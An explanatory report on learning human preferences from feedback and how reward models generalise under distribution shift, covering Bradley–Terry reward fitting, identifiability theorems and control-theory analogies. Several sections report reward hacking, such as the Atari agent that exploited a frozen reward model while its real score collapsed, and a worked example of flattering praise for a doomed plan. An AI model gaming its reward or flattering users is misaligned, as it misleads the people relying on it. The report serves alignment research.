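# Learning what people would want in situations far from the training data

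## Learning what people want from feedback: the basic terms

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its most widely used methods rely on feedback. People compare, rate or correct what a system does, and developers adjust the system to match those judgments. But people can judge only so many cases, and a system in use also acts in cases nobody judged. Often these are similar enough to the judged cases for the lessons to carry over. When they aren't, the system needs another source of information about what people would want. Without one, its developers are relying on an assumption. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course, is useful for thinking about this problem because it distinguishes following a plan fixed in advance (an open loop) from correcting course based on observations along the way (a closed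 loop).

### From comparisons to behaviour

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their comparisons, ratings, corrections or behaviour. Comparisons became the standard data for language models because people can say which of two answers is better even when they can't describe what makes an answer good. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard training method to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. Its developers first used roughly 10,000 examples to teach a text-continuing model to answer questions. They then collected comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and used them to train the model further on 31,000 prompts.

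In one of Lambert's examples of a comparison, a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer bluntly tells them to practise and stop overthinking; another sympathises and suggests a single run-through and some rest. An annotator reads both and marks the better one. Developers use many such judgments to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour or an outcome. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number.

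The annotators never supply numbers, so the fitting needs some link between numbers and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers A to B the logistic function of the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the sympathetic answer 2 and the blunt answer 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that annotators would pick the sympathetic answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator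 chose the sympathetic answer and 1.31 if they chose the blunt one, so an unexpected choice changes the model more than an expected one. The same formula works for comparing stretches of behaviour, such as a few moves by a robot. *RENEW* (2026) presents it that way, with a separate label for ties.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of the predictions. A model fitted only to comparisons can therefore rank two answers without containing any information about whether either is acceptable.

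The fitted numbers can also misrepresent what people value when people's judgments depend on information the reward model doesn't have. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a toy case in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below a dividing line are worth exactly their number, while options above it are worth either double their number or nothing, with even odds, depending on a hidden circumstance. Every option is still worth its number on average, so the option with the highest number is best. But a safe option just below the line beats all lower options every time, while a gamble beats them only half the time. The fitted reward in effect counts how many alternatives an option beats, so it is highest just below the line and ranks the options incorrectly. Real data has hidden circumstances too. In one well-known dataset, some annotators judged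 helpfulness and others harmlessness, and a standard reward model has no information about which they were judging.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying:

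$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's answer, and D_KL measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy π_ref. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward, including reward that the reward model assigns by mistake. Lambert calls optimising for this mistaken reward over-optimisation.

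In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. People don't have to give feedback on every action, because the reward model supplies it when they don't. They state two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They mention that machine learning is known to perform poorly outside the training data, and call this "relevant but not contradictory" to the first assumption. That is fair, but "accurately enough" has to mean accurate on the cases the system will meet, and the training data may contain few of those.

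### What developers train on now

Human comparisons no longer dominate training as they did in 2022. Lambert's September 2026 edition, drawing on developers' technical reports, describes three main kinds of training that follow the initial training on web text: imitation of example answers, the preference training just described, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last kind, a program judges the answers, for instance by checking a mathematical result or running tests on code. These checks don't directly measure taste, tact or priorities, but they cost little and their results are hard to dispute.

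DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined all three. Its developers began with more than 100,000 filtered samples of reasoning and ran large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems. They then trained the model to imitate about 800,000 selected samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning. The last stage combined automatic checks with preference reward models. Several recent developers add a step in which a single student model learns from multiple specialist teacher models. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, while Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each. Developers disagree about this step.

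Much of the example data is also synthetic. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published the whole recipe, was trained on about a million example answers that came largely from other models, including GPT-4o. People's wishes still shape such a model, but partly indirectly, through what the older models had learned. Less is known about the leading commercial systems. ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, according to Lambert, but developers of the most complex models have not released full details.

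### Three kinds of distribution shift

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets up a supervised learning problem by starting with a distribution over pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Any learned function depends on its training examples, and the training distribution is the range of situations those examples came from, with their frequencies. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. A reward model can fit its training data well and still "fail to adapt to unseen scenarios" (*Act-Adaptive Margin*, 2025).

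Some shifts come from outside the system, as when a firm trains an assistant on office correspondence and then sells it to hospitals, or when a new law changes what customers ask about. If the developers keep collecting verdicts, they can retrain the system on the new cases. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *low stakes alignment* that a system retrained this way will behave poorly for a while and then adapt. He limits the claim to settings where a small number of decisions can't matter much.

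Other shifts come from optimising the policy itself. In reinforcement learning, the probability of a sequence of events depends on both how the policy chooses and how the environment responds, so changing the policy changes the mix of situations even if the environment stays the same. In Lambert's thermostat example, the policy flips the heater at random early in training, and the room swings between hot and cold. Once it has learned, the room stays close to 70°F nearly all the time. The training data for a reward model fitted to verdicts on the early behaviour includes plenty of freezing rooms but comparatively little of the careful switching that the later policy does. In ordinary language-model training, the prompts come from a fixed set, so only the answers shift. The policy moves towards answers that earn high reward, whether or not the annotators ever compared anything similar. For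 an agent working over many steps, both the situations and the responses shift, since each action helps determine what the agent faces next.

Finally, people can change what they want, so last year's verdict may no longer hold for the same request in the same circumstances. A commenter on Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that someone given a different set of life experiences would end up a different person with different values. According to the same discussion, even the order in which someone hears two moral arguments might change their considered aims. New inputs and inputs created by the policy leave the old verdicts true of the old cases, but a change in what people want makes some of those verdicts out of date, and collecting more verdicts from the same period does not help.

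Distribution shift does not always cause trouble. Suppose a house-sitter has left every letter unopened on the hall table for a month, and the owner is happy with this. Two rules fit that month equally well: leave the owner's post alone, and do whatever the owner would want with the post. If a letter comes in a purple envelope for the first time, the house-sitter would leave it on the table under either rule. If a letter comes stamped "final notice, reply by Friday", the house-sitter would leave it there under the first rule but phone the owner under the second. This report calls the purple envelope merely unfamiliar. It calls the final notice far outside the training distribution, because it is so unlike the training examples that several rules that fit those examples equally well give different answers.

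### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a system must settle without asking depends on what its developers want it to learn. Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing that person's goals after their death. At the narrow end, it learns, for example, that the person is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, without trying to work out what the person ultimately wants from life.

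Ambitious value learning aims to find a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome or history) that a system could safely maximise anywhere. Copying what people do will not yield one, because people make mistakes. Someone who stays up late and is tired the next day may have valued the evening more than the sleep, or may have made a mistake. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* points out that behaviour alone cannot settle both what people want and where they err, so the learner needs an additional assumption about the errors. Shah's essay treats the whole project as a question of definition. He assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. This assumption lets him set aside distribution shift, which no actual developer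 can do.

Narrow value learning means learning to produce behaviour that people want within some domain. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah describes each instance by the range of inputs on which it gives sensible results, so narrowness is a matter of degree. Learning what food someone likes is very narrow, while learning their life goals and helping with them is much less so. One reason he gives for avoiding ambitious value learning, beyond the shortage of data, is that people "haven't even developed the criteria" by which they would judge situations nobody has seen. Christiano's examples are population ethics and unforeseen technologies.

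Christiano doubts that anything short of the ambitious approach can solve the problem he ultimately cares about, because capable machines will eventually make plans no person would think of. But he defends the narrow approach by arguing that it covers more than it seems to. People already want to stay in control of their AI systems and to understand their own wishes better, and a system might learn to help with both. Such a system could keep gathering data and asking its users questions as circumstances changed. Its success would depend largely on whether it asked those questions in time and whether people could answer them.

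### Online learning and regret

Online learning is a mathematical theory of learning that continues during use. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) presents algorithms that make a prediction on each case as it arrives and then update on the feedback. Ordinary statistical learning separates training from testing and assumes that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Online learning drops that assumption, so the cases may come from any source and may even be chosen to cause errors.

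Without a fixed distribution, there is no average case on which to measure performance, so the theory measures regret, which is how much worse a system's total result is than that of a reference policy facing the same task. Suppose a spam filter misfiles 60 of its first 1,000 messages, and the best single rule, chosen with hindsight, would have misfiled 45. The filter's regret is 15, or 0.015 per message. If the regret has grown only to 50 after 10,000 messages, it has fallen to 0.005 per message, and the filter's average performance is approaching the rule's. Christiano uses an aligned model of comparable ability as the reference, but a human mentor could also be used. Low regret is only as reassuring as the reference is good, and a system with a guarantee on its total regret can still make bad decisions, particularly early on.

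The theory also depends on what feedback the learner gets. After each guess, the learner might find out the right answer, or only whether the guess was right. In his foreword to Orabona's book, the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions a more awkward case, a spam filter that gets feedback from users only on the messages that reached the inbox. Users won't report a legitimate message that was filtered out unless they look in the spam folder, so the filter can keep making that mistake.

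## Why feedback on familiar situations leaves unfamiliar ones undecided

Like the spam filter, a system trained on human comparisons gets no feedback on some kinds of case, namely those its annotators never judged. Further verdicts on the kinds they did judge won't solve the problem. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People judge only a limited range of situations.
2. Several different rules reproduce those judgments equally well. Noise isn't the reason, since the rules would still tie if people went on judging the same range of situations forever.
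3. Some of these rules disagree about situations that the system will meet later.
4. Training still has to produce one rule. The feedback can't separate the candidates, so something else does, such as the design of the network or a penalty on large weights. Machine-learning researchers call this the learner's inductive bias: its tendency to settle on one rule rather than another that fits the same data.

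In those later situations, the system's behaviour depends on its inductive bias. It may still behave well, but not because of the feedback. This argument depends mostly on the claim that the rules give different answers, which isn't true in every situation. In the house-sitter's case, the rules gave the same answer for the purple envelope but different answers for the final notice.

### Two features that always go together

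Suppose the reward for an answer depends on two features. Feature a is 1 if the answer solves the user's problem and 0 if it doesn't. Feature b is 1 if the answer pleases the user and 0 if it doesn't. In every training example, the answers that solved the problem also pleased the user, so a and b were always equal. The developers fit a reward of the form

$$r = wa + (1-w)b, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

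When a = b, the reward equals a for every value of w, so the predicted choices and the penalty for errors are also the same. For example, the predicted chance that annotators pick an answer with both features over an answer with neither is 73%, whatever the value of w.

Then a user asks about a business plan that can't work. One answer explains why (a = 1, b = 0), while the other praises the plan (a = 0, b = 1). Their rewards are w and 1 − w, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives

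$$P(\text{explanation} \succ \text{praise}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2w-1)}}$$

The model predicts that people would choose the explanation 27% of the time if w = 0, 50% if w = 0.5, and 73% if w = 1. Even a million more comparisons in which a equals b would not narrow that range. A later section covers ways to construct comparisons in which the two features differ, which would narrow it.

Even this range depends on the assumption that neither feature can count against an answer, which keeps w between 0 and 1. Without that limit, w = 3 and w = −2 fit the training data just as well, but the first predicts 99% and the second less than 1%. A policy that maximises reward gives the explanation every time if w is 0.51 and never if w is 0.49, rather than dividing its answers in the predicted proportions.

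### What unlimited feedback would settle

Real feedback is scarce and noisy, which makes it hard to tell how much of the problem would go away with more of it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answered this by assuming unlimited data. They treat a type of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function into data. They treat a use of the learned reward, such as computing the best policy, as another function g. The feedback is good enough for the use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result:

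$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In the worked example, f gives the comparisons with a = b, and g gives the choice between explanation and praise. The condition fails because every value of w produces the same data, but different values can lead to different choices.

The results on comparisons are reassuring for a single fixed environment. If annotators compare every possible stretch of behaviour and their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur in that environment. The mistakes help because how often annotators pick the worse option shows how close the two options are in reward. Annotators who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the options. If annotators compare only complete runs from the start, the data leave more undetermined, including the reward of any state that no run can reach.

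Skalse and colleagues note that if the states reachable in a new environment are very different from those in training, no guarantee about the learned reward is possible, and it will depend mostly on inductive bias. They also prove that much smaller changes can rule out a guarantee for some types of feedback, such as expert demonstrations, which depend only on how valuable each action is on average. Suppose that pressing a button leads to outcome X or outcome Y with even odds, and that the expert's behaviour shows pressing it to be worth 1. X and Y might be worth 1 each, or 2 and 0, or −8 and 10. If the button leads to Y nine times out of ten in the new environment, pressing it is worth 1, 0.2 or 8.2 respectively. According to the theorem, whatever values one chooses for the actions whose odds have changed, some reward function that fits the training data will yield them.

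The theorem holds only if rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions. An annotator who compared X with Y directly would close this particular gap, so if both outcomes came up in training, that is a reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations. All these results also assume that people choose as the learner's formula describes, an assumption that Skalse and colleagues think is unlikely to hold perfectly.

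### How a small average error becomes a large one

A reward model can also be accurate on average over the training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose it scores one odd type of answer too high by 10 and makes no other errors. If the starting policy gives that type of answer once in 10,000 times, the model's average error on the policy's answers is 0.001. A test on a few thousand typical answers would probably miss the error.

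Given enough training, reinforcement learning would probably find a rare type of answer that the reward model overrates, because it searches for high reward. The penalty for straying from the starting policy may not prevent this. If the starting policy gives that type of answer one time in 10,000, a policy that gives only that type has a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2, from it. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92, far less than the mistaken reward of 10. More generally, if the starting policy gives a type of answer with probability p, the reward error that can go unnoticed there grows in proportion to 1/p, while the penalty for moving there grows only as ln(1/p). Raising β above 1.1 would make the penalty in this example exceed the mistaken reward, but it would also hold back improvements developers want.

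A low training error doesn't guarantee low regret, because the error is an average over the situations in the training data, while the regret depends on the situations the new policy brings about.

### When people's choices include mistakes

The results so far assume that the learner has the right account of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but their learner knows exactly what a person would do in every state of a fully understood environment. No situation is unfamiliar to it, and it only has to work out what the person wants.

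"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" explains behaviour using a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, if someone stays up late and is tired the next day, she might want nothing and simply have these habits. She might also want exactly what she does at each moment, including being tired, or want the opposite and pick the worst option every time. These explanations all fit her behaviour perfectly, even though they are absurd.

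Preferring simpler explanations would normally rule out such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of reward function and planner, and find that it doesn't help. The absurd explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple. A preference for simplicity therefore can't determine whether a person likes something or hates it. If a learner can't exclude any reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

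These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because an account of human biases would need so much detail. The point about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which no observation can supply. The Bradley–Terry formula already contains one, that people's errors are random and become rarer as the difference between the options grows. This excludes the possibility that annotators hate everything they choose. But a reward model built on the formula is only as reliable as the assumption about errors, which can fail in ordinary ways.

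### Hidden context

A reward fitted to people's choices can rank options wrongly when those choices depend on a hidden circumstance. In Hadfield-Menell's toy case, options below a dividing line are safe, and those above it are double-or-nothing gambles whose outcome depends on the circumstance. If the line is at 0.8, the options' average values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both options in a comparison share the same circumstance, then an option just below the line beats 90% of the alternatives, counting a tie as half a win. An option at 0.5 beats 60%, and the option at 1.0 beats only 55%. The fitted reward ranks options by these win rates, as the voting rule called the Borda count does, so it places the option at 0.5 above the option at 1.0, which is worth twice as much on average.

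More data of the same kind would only confirm the wrong ranking. The even odds also come from the training distribution, which may change. If the gambles later pay off every time, each is worth at least 1.6, but the old scores still rank them below a safe option worth 0.5. Hadfield-Menell adds that annotators who understand the counting rule have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposes a remedy in which the reward model predicts a range of rewards for each option. In the toy case, the range is wide above the line. The method also gave wider ranges for answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks often set helpfulness against harmlessness, and the training data combined judgments of both. A wide range is a sign that something is missing from the data, but developers still have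 to find out what. Researchers don't yet know under what conditions the predicted ranges are accurate.

### What experiments have found

The early evidence comes from reward models that stopped learning while the policy kept training. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. When people kept giving feedback during training, they could correct loopholes in the reward model as the agent found them.

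Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. It labelled the comparisons, they fitted a second reward model to its labels, and they then optimised answers against the second model while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

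$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). Taken at face value, the formula puts the peak at 37% of the distance d at which the policy has lost all its gains, or about 14% of the KL divergence. Developers can't see this peak during training if they look only at the score they are optimising.

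*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline. It is less clear how much feedback it would take to postpone the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but found no explicit law for its effect.

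In these experiments, optimisation caused the shift. In others, researchers train on one source of comparisons and test on another. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. A DPO policy implies a reward, which one can calculate from how much training changed the probability of each answer. On data like the training data, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with ordinary reward models ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, both did worse, but ordinary reward models were ahead more than 90% of the time, by an average of 3 percentage points and at most 7. These were small models from 2024, but the result illustrates the argument. The two methods fitted the same comparisons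 about equally well, but because they learn differently, they led to different verdicts on data from other sources.

The broadest recent test is *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026). They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on preferences about summaries of informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also trained on an engineering forum and tested on a cooking forum. They used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to judge whether each output was better than a human reference. The table gives the share of Llama's summaries judged better than the reference. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods, while KTO and ORPO, like DPO, don't use a separate reward model.

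| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond web text | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Imitation, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| Imitation, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the gap between the Reddit and news columns, which is 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO. This gap can be misleading, because DPO, PPO and GRPO end up within two points of each other on news, and GRPO's gap is small because it did worse on Reddit. The untrained model already had a gap of 29 points. DPO on Reddit preferences raised the result on news from 36% to 58%, so much of what it learned did carry over. But a developer who had tested only on Reddit would have expected 90% on news and got 58%.

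The results also varied with the task and the model. OLMo with DPO scored about 41% on both kinds of summary. On the forum questions, the gaps were mostly close to zero, perhaps because both engineers and cooks value clear, direct answers. But the judge may have missed some differences. When asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on the engineering forum wrote about dripping fat, smoke and the risk of fire, and the judge still counted this as helpful.

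### Repairs, and how large a shift they were tested on

Karouzos and colleagues got their best results on news by training the smaller model to imitate news summaries written by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The smaller model's score on news rose to 83%, and a tenth of this synthetic data worked about as well, but the outputs became nearly uniform. No person compared news summaries for this training. The information about what makes a good one came from the larger model, and some of the score may reflect preferences that the larger model shares with the judge.

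Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose DIAL, a method that uses human comparisons from one domain and only unlabelled examples from another. One part of the network learns to predict from the model's internal representations which domain an example came from, and training changes the representations until it no longer can. Another part learns the human preferences from the same representations. The hope is that people care about what the two domains have in common.

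The researchers tested DIAL in four settings. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from tidy to messy text. In both cases, they had made one version from the other by machine translation or rewriting, so the underlying questions and preferences stayed the same. In a third test, which used ten labelled examples and a large unlabelled set from the same source, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. This tests learning from few labelled examples more than handling a shift in the data.

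The fourth setting comes closest to a real change in what people are judging. The reward model learned from ratings of short fragments of student arguments and then scored whole essays. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while a model trained on essay ratings reached 0.86. Wu and Choudhury leave drastic shifts to future work.

They also prove a bound on the error in the new domain:

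$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,K\,W_1$$

Here K limits how quickly the learned reward can change from one case to a similar one, and W₁ measures the distance between the two domains. But the bound can hold only if people's own verdicts also carry over to the new domain. If people reversed their preference on a slightly different set of prompts, the reward model would go from mostly right to mostly wrong even though the distance was tiny. Wu and Choudhury describe such a case, in which a model learns to pick the odd one out from examples of a vegetable among fruit. In the new domain, a fruit appears among vegetables. DIAL can make the two domains look alike and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is wrong every time there.

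Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trains one reward model on several domains so that policies optimised against it match people's preferences in each. The method beat other methods on 22 held-out datasets, 4 for generating text with a given sentiment and 18 for answering questions. It assumes that training and test domains come from a common pool, and it still needs example answers from the new domain.

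In robotics, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tries to infer the intention behind a demonstration. Suppose someone keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot might learn to avoid laptops, when the person's aim was to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. In GIFT, a language model compares the person's demonstrations with behaviour the person didn't choose and describes the intention in words. When a new object appears, the language model decides which training object plays the same role, and the robot applies its old reward function as if the new object were that one. For example, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class will also pack modelling clay, but leave behind a toothbrush or a dish scrubber.

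Across four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT predicted which of two movements a person would prefer better than methods based on visual or verbal similarity. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. The objects were new, but the tasks and the intentions behind them were the same as in training. Replacing a new object with a familiar one also discards whatever makes the new one different. Wet clay is an art supply, for example, but it might ruin the sketchbook next to it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT depends on the inferred intention and does not abstain when it is uncertain. A metal paintbrush might belong with a pencil, as an art supply, or with a screwdriver, as a metal object, depending on what the person wanted.

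Each of these repairs works by adding something to the original feedback: a larger model's answers, unlabelled examples, more domains or a language model's common sense. The tests covered only situations on which people had already formed a view.

### Whether a learner's built-in assumptions can pick the right rule

People face underdetermination too. A new house-sitter has seen only a few examples of what the owner wants, but would still phone about the final notice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and that these judgments often agree, even though the same theorems apply to people. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A machine with similar assumptions could do about as well as people.

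A learner might acquire these assumptions from everything else it learns. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent competent at a broad range of real tasks may already need concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people believe. A little feedback might then be enough to show which of these concepts people want it to follow. GIFT is a small example, since its language model already had a concept of art supplies. A later section covers whether a language model's own values carry over in this way. As evidence against the idea, Leike and colleagues also mention that tiny alterations to an image, which a person would ignore, can completely change how a network classifies it. A learner may match people on ordinary cases while relying on quite different features.

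The theorems are compatible with this reply. Skalse and colleagues show that some reward function fits the data and goes badly wrong elsewhere, but they don't show that training will find it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that assuming simplicity is not enough for a learner that assumes nothing else about people. They expect that a modest set of further assumptions might be enough.

In the worked example, a learner that penalises the squares of the weights settles on w = 0.5 and predicts an even split between explanation and praise. A learner biased towards using only one feature settles on 0 or 1 and predicts 27% or 73%. If people want explanations, one of these learners might happen to get it right, but its training record would be the same as the others'. To tell which learner has the right bias, developers need people's verdicts on cases where the rules disagree, or some other evidence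 about how the learner generalises.

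## Alignment as a feedback-control problem

A robot has to cope with limited motor power, late sensor readings and "disturbances that cannot be enumerated in advance" (*Physical AI*, 2026). Engineers keep machines on course in such conditions through feedback, in which the machine measures the effects of its actions and adjusts. In an essay on the interaction between people and AI systems, Rohin Shah draws a lesson from this for alignment methods in general.

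### Why a plan fixed in advance fails

Shah's example is a car that has to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Someone would have to work out every turn of the wheel beforehand, using exact forecasts of the weather, the road surface and the other traffic. This is possible in principle. In practice, a heading that is wrong by half a degree puts the car almost nine metres off course after a kilometre, and later errors add to the first. The car is running in an open loop. A driver who watches the road is running in a closed loop and can manage with much rougher forecasts. The argument goes as follows:

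1. No plan fixed in advance survives disturbances that nobody foresaw. For many motion tasks, control theorists can prove that a controller with sensors will reach its goal even if an adversary picks the disturbances, as long as their size is bounded. For almost any plan without sensors, some disturbance makes it fail.
2. New technologies and new surroundings will change what people want, and nobody can foresee how. To a system that acts on people's behalf, these changes are disturbances.
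3. So a system that acts for a long time needs some source of information about what people want in radically different circumstances, unless it learned at the start what they would want in all of them.

Ambitious value learning is the exception in the third step, and corresponds to computing the whole route before setting off. Shah's conclusion concerns systems that learn only narrow preferences and act on their own for a very long time. He suggests thinking of centuries, though the argument also applies to shorter periods if circumstances change quickly.

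He does not conclude that a person must steer the system every few steps, since the information can come from elsewhere, such as simulated people. Developers may not need to build a separate mechanism to get it. A good assistant notices when an employer's wishes have changed, and a helpful AI system might ask about such changes because asking is a good way to help.

The analogy is weakest at the second step. Wind pushes a car off the road, but a change in what people want moves the road itself. A closed loop can follow a moving target, as a radar dish follows an aircraft, but only if the sensor measures the gap between the system and the target's new position. Shah's argument therefore shows that information is needed, but not that anyone can supply it. The proofs in the first step also require a bound on the disturbances, and it is hard to say what would bound the changes in people's circumstances.

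### A test for alignment methods

The conclusion leads us to ask, of any alignment method, where the system gets its information about what people want in situations far outside the training distribution.

A system that learns a utility function once and then maximises it runs in an open loop with respect to people's wishes, because nothing it observes can change the function. This is true even if its sensors are excellent and it reacts to everything around it, which would make it closed-loop with respect to the world. All its information about what people want comes from the training data and the learner's inductive bias, so it passes the test only if the function was right everywhere from the start. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiment had the same weakness.

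Other proposals define the system's goal as doing whatever idealised human judges would conclude it should do after thinking for a long time, perhaps in a simulation. This method can pass without any living person stepping in, because the judges can consider situations that did not exist during training. Shah adds the condition that the judges must have experiences similar to those of real people. Suppose a new drug lets people go without sleep. Judges who have reflected for a thousand simulated years, but have never met anyone who takes the drug, may reason well from outdated information. The system would then need sensors to keep the simulation up to date, even though it never asks anyone for a verdict.

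Ordinary preference learning counts as feedback control if developers keep collecting comparisons and retraining, but the feedback loop is slow. If an assistant handles a million requests a day and its developers retrain it once a month, it makes about 30 million decisions between corrections.

### Drift and delay in numbers

A small calculation shows how much feedback helps and how delay can spoil it. Suppose a system's error e grows by 1 at every step, while a controller removes a fraction k of the error it measured d steps earlier:

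$$e_{t+1} = e_t + 1 - k\,e_{t-d}$$

With no correction (k = 0), the error reaches 100 after 100 steps. If the controller removes half of the current error at each step (k = 0.5, d = 0), the error rises from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and settles at 2, where each correction removes 1 and cancels the drift. The controller needs no information about what causes the drift.

Now suppose the measurements arrive late. The table shows the error at various steps, starting from zero, with the same 50% correction.

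| Step | No correction | No delay | Delay of two steps | Delay of three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| 19 | 19 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 26 | 26 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −2.2 |
| 33 | 33 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

With a delay of two steps, the error swings around 2 and the swings die out, but with a delay of three, they grow without limit. The controller keeps responding to an error that has already gone, so it pushes the system past the target and then reacts late to the overshoot too.

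A standard result gives the largest fraction the controller can remove without causing growing swings:

$$k < 2\cos\!\left(\frac{d\,\pi}{2d+1}\right)$$

The limit is 0.62 for a delay of two steps, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten. A slower loop therefore has to correct more gently, which leaves a larger permanent error because the error settles at 1/k. With a delay of ten steps, the permanent error is at least 6.7. Delay has a similar effect on the regret bounds in a later section.

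### The parts of the loop in an AI system

Each part of the control problem has a counterpart in alignment.

| Part | In a car | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The lane | What people want, including in new situations |
| Sensor | Cameras | Ratings, complaints, safety tests, tools for reading a model's internal state |
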